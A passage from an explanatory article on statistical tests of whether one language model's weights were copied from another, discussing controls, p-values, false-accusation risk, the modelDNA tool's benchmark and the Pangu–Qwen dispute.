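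A second test adds most when it could fail for different reasons from the first. For Pangu, pairing a PDF score with a matching of individual units would be better than pairing it with GhostSpec. Behaviour can also help. In a 2024 dispute, investigators linked the model Llama3-V to a MiniCPM model using questions about rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. If the training examples behind such answers are private, a similar training recipe can't easily explain why both models give them, although distillation could.

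### How many controls are enough?

Ranking a suspect among *n* independent controls gives a conformal p-value of at least 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.125 for seven controls. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 controls. GhostSpec's comparison includes four models that are probably independent of Qwen2.5 14B: Llama 2 13B, Qwen1.5 14B, Yi-1.5 9B and StableLM 2 12B. Pangu scores higher with Qwen2.5 14B than any of them does, but its p-value is 0.2, the lowest possible with four controls.

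A large gap between the suspect and the controls can be persuasive even when the p-value is not. But both assume that an innocent suspect would resemble the controls. If Huawei had trained Pangu independently with settings close to Alibaba's, a hundred controls trained in other ways could all score low and still give a misleading result. Where the architectures match, Zhu and colleagues' exact test avoids this problem by using shuffled copies of the base model as controls.

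The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of comparisons. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs and its errors were independent, comparing an innocent model with 37 possible bases would produce at least one false match 31% of the time. To keep that chance near 1%, the error rate for each comparison would have to be below 0.03%.

Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations when copying is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models that developers describe as trained from scratch are really copies. A test that finds all 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others will also flag about 10 models that were trained from scratch. A match from broad screening should therefore be checked with a more careful test before anyone publishes it.

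### What modelDNA's benchmark measures

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed relation. It combines four measurements into a probability: the correlation of standard deviations across layers, the similarity of scaling factors and biases, the cosine similarity of the weights, and the similarity of singular values. The tool reports a match if the probability is at least 0.90, and suggestive but unresolved evidence if it is between 0.50 and 0.90. It also declares a tie if two matching candidates from the same family are within 0.03 of each other.

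If the tool can't compute one of the measurements, it fills in the average for unrelated pairs. This pulls the result towards "unrelated", although Bin Adil and Aamir say that missing evidence then counts neither way. The substitution protects the accused developer, but it also makes a low probability based on incomplete measurements poor evidence of independence.

The tool was tested on 15 public models, using eight candidate base models. In each case, the parent model's developers had documented the relation. The scores exclude two of the 15, a depth-upscaled model and a packed 4-bit copy, because the tool cannot handle them.

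| Result | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Related pairs above 0.90 | 13 of 13 |
| Unrelated pairs above 0.90 | 0 of 107 |
| Lowest probability for a related pair | 0.943 |
| Highest probability for an unrelated pair | 0.660 |
| True parent ranked first | 13 of 13 |

This is a clean separation, but the sample is small. Even if the 107 unrelated pairs were independent, finding no false positives would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2.8%. The same models appear in many pairs, so the uncertainty is larger. Thirteen correct matches are also compatible with a tool that misses one descendant in five.

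The benchmark also provides little evidence about the problem in the Pangu dispute. The two models in each unrelated pair come from different families, because many wrong candidates within a family still share ancestry with the model being traced. This sensibly avoids mislabelled pairs, but it leaves out models that one developer trained separately with a similar recipe. To measure how often the tool mistakes a similar recipe for inheritance, the benchmark would need pairs such as LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B.

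The probabilities are less reliable than the rankings. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted them to artificial models, so a result of 0.94 does not necessarily mean a 94% chance of descent.

### Wording the result

ModelDNA describes a match as weights that are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a base, and prints the scores of unrelated pairs beside it. It flags a contradiction only if the weights contradict an explicit claim by the publisher. A missing entry for the base model doesn't count as a false claim. A human tester can follow the same rules, and should say separately whether the evidence shows which model came first.

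A negative result needs equally careful wording. "The test found no relation" is accurate if the test could have detected one. Even then, the result does not prove that the models are independent, because a developer can deliberately disguise inherited weights.

It would be fair to say that Pangu Pro MoE's layer statistics and singular values resemble those of the Qwen2.5 14B family more than those of the other models tested, and that descent from that family is a plausible explanation. Anyone saying so should add that some separately trained models get similar scores on the same kinds of measurement, and that Huawei denies the derivation. The published scores justify comparing the weights directly, but they don't establish that Huawei copied the model.
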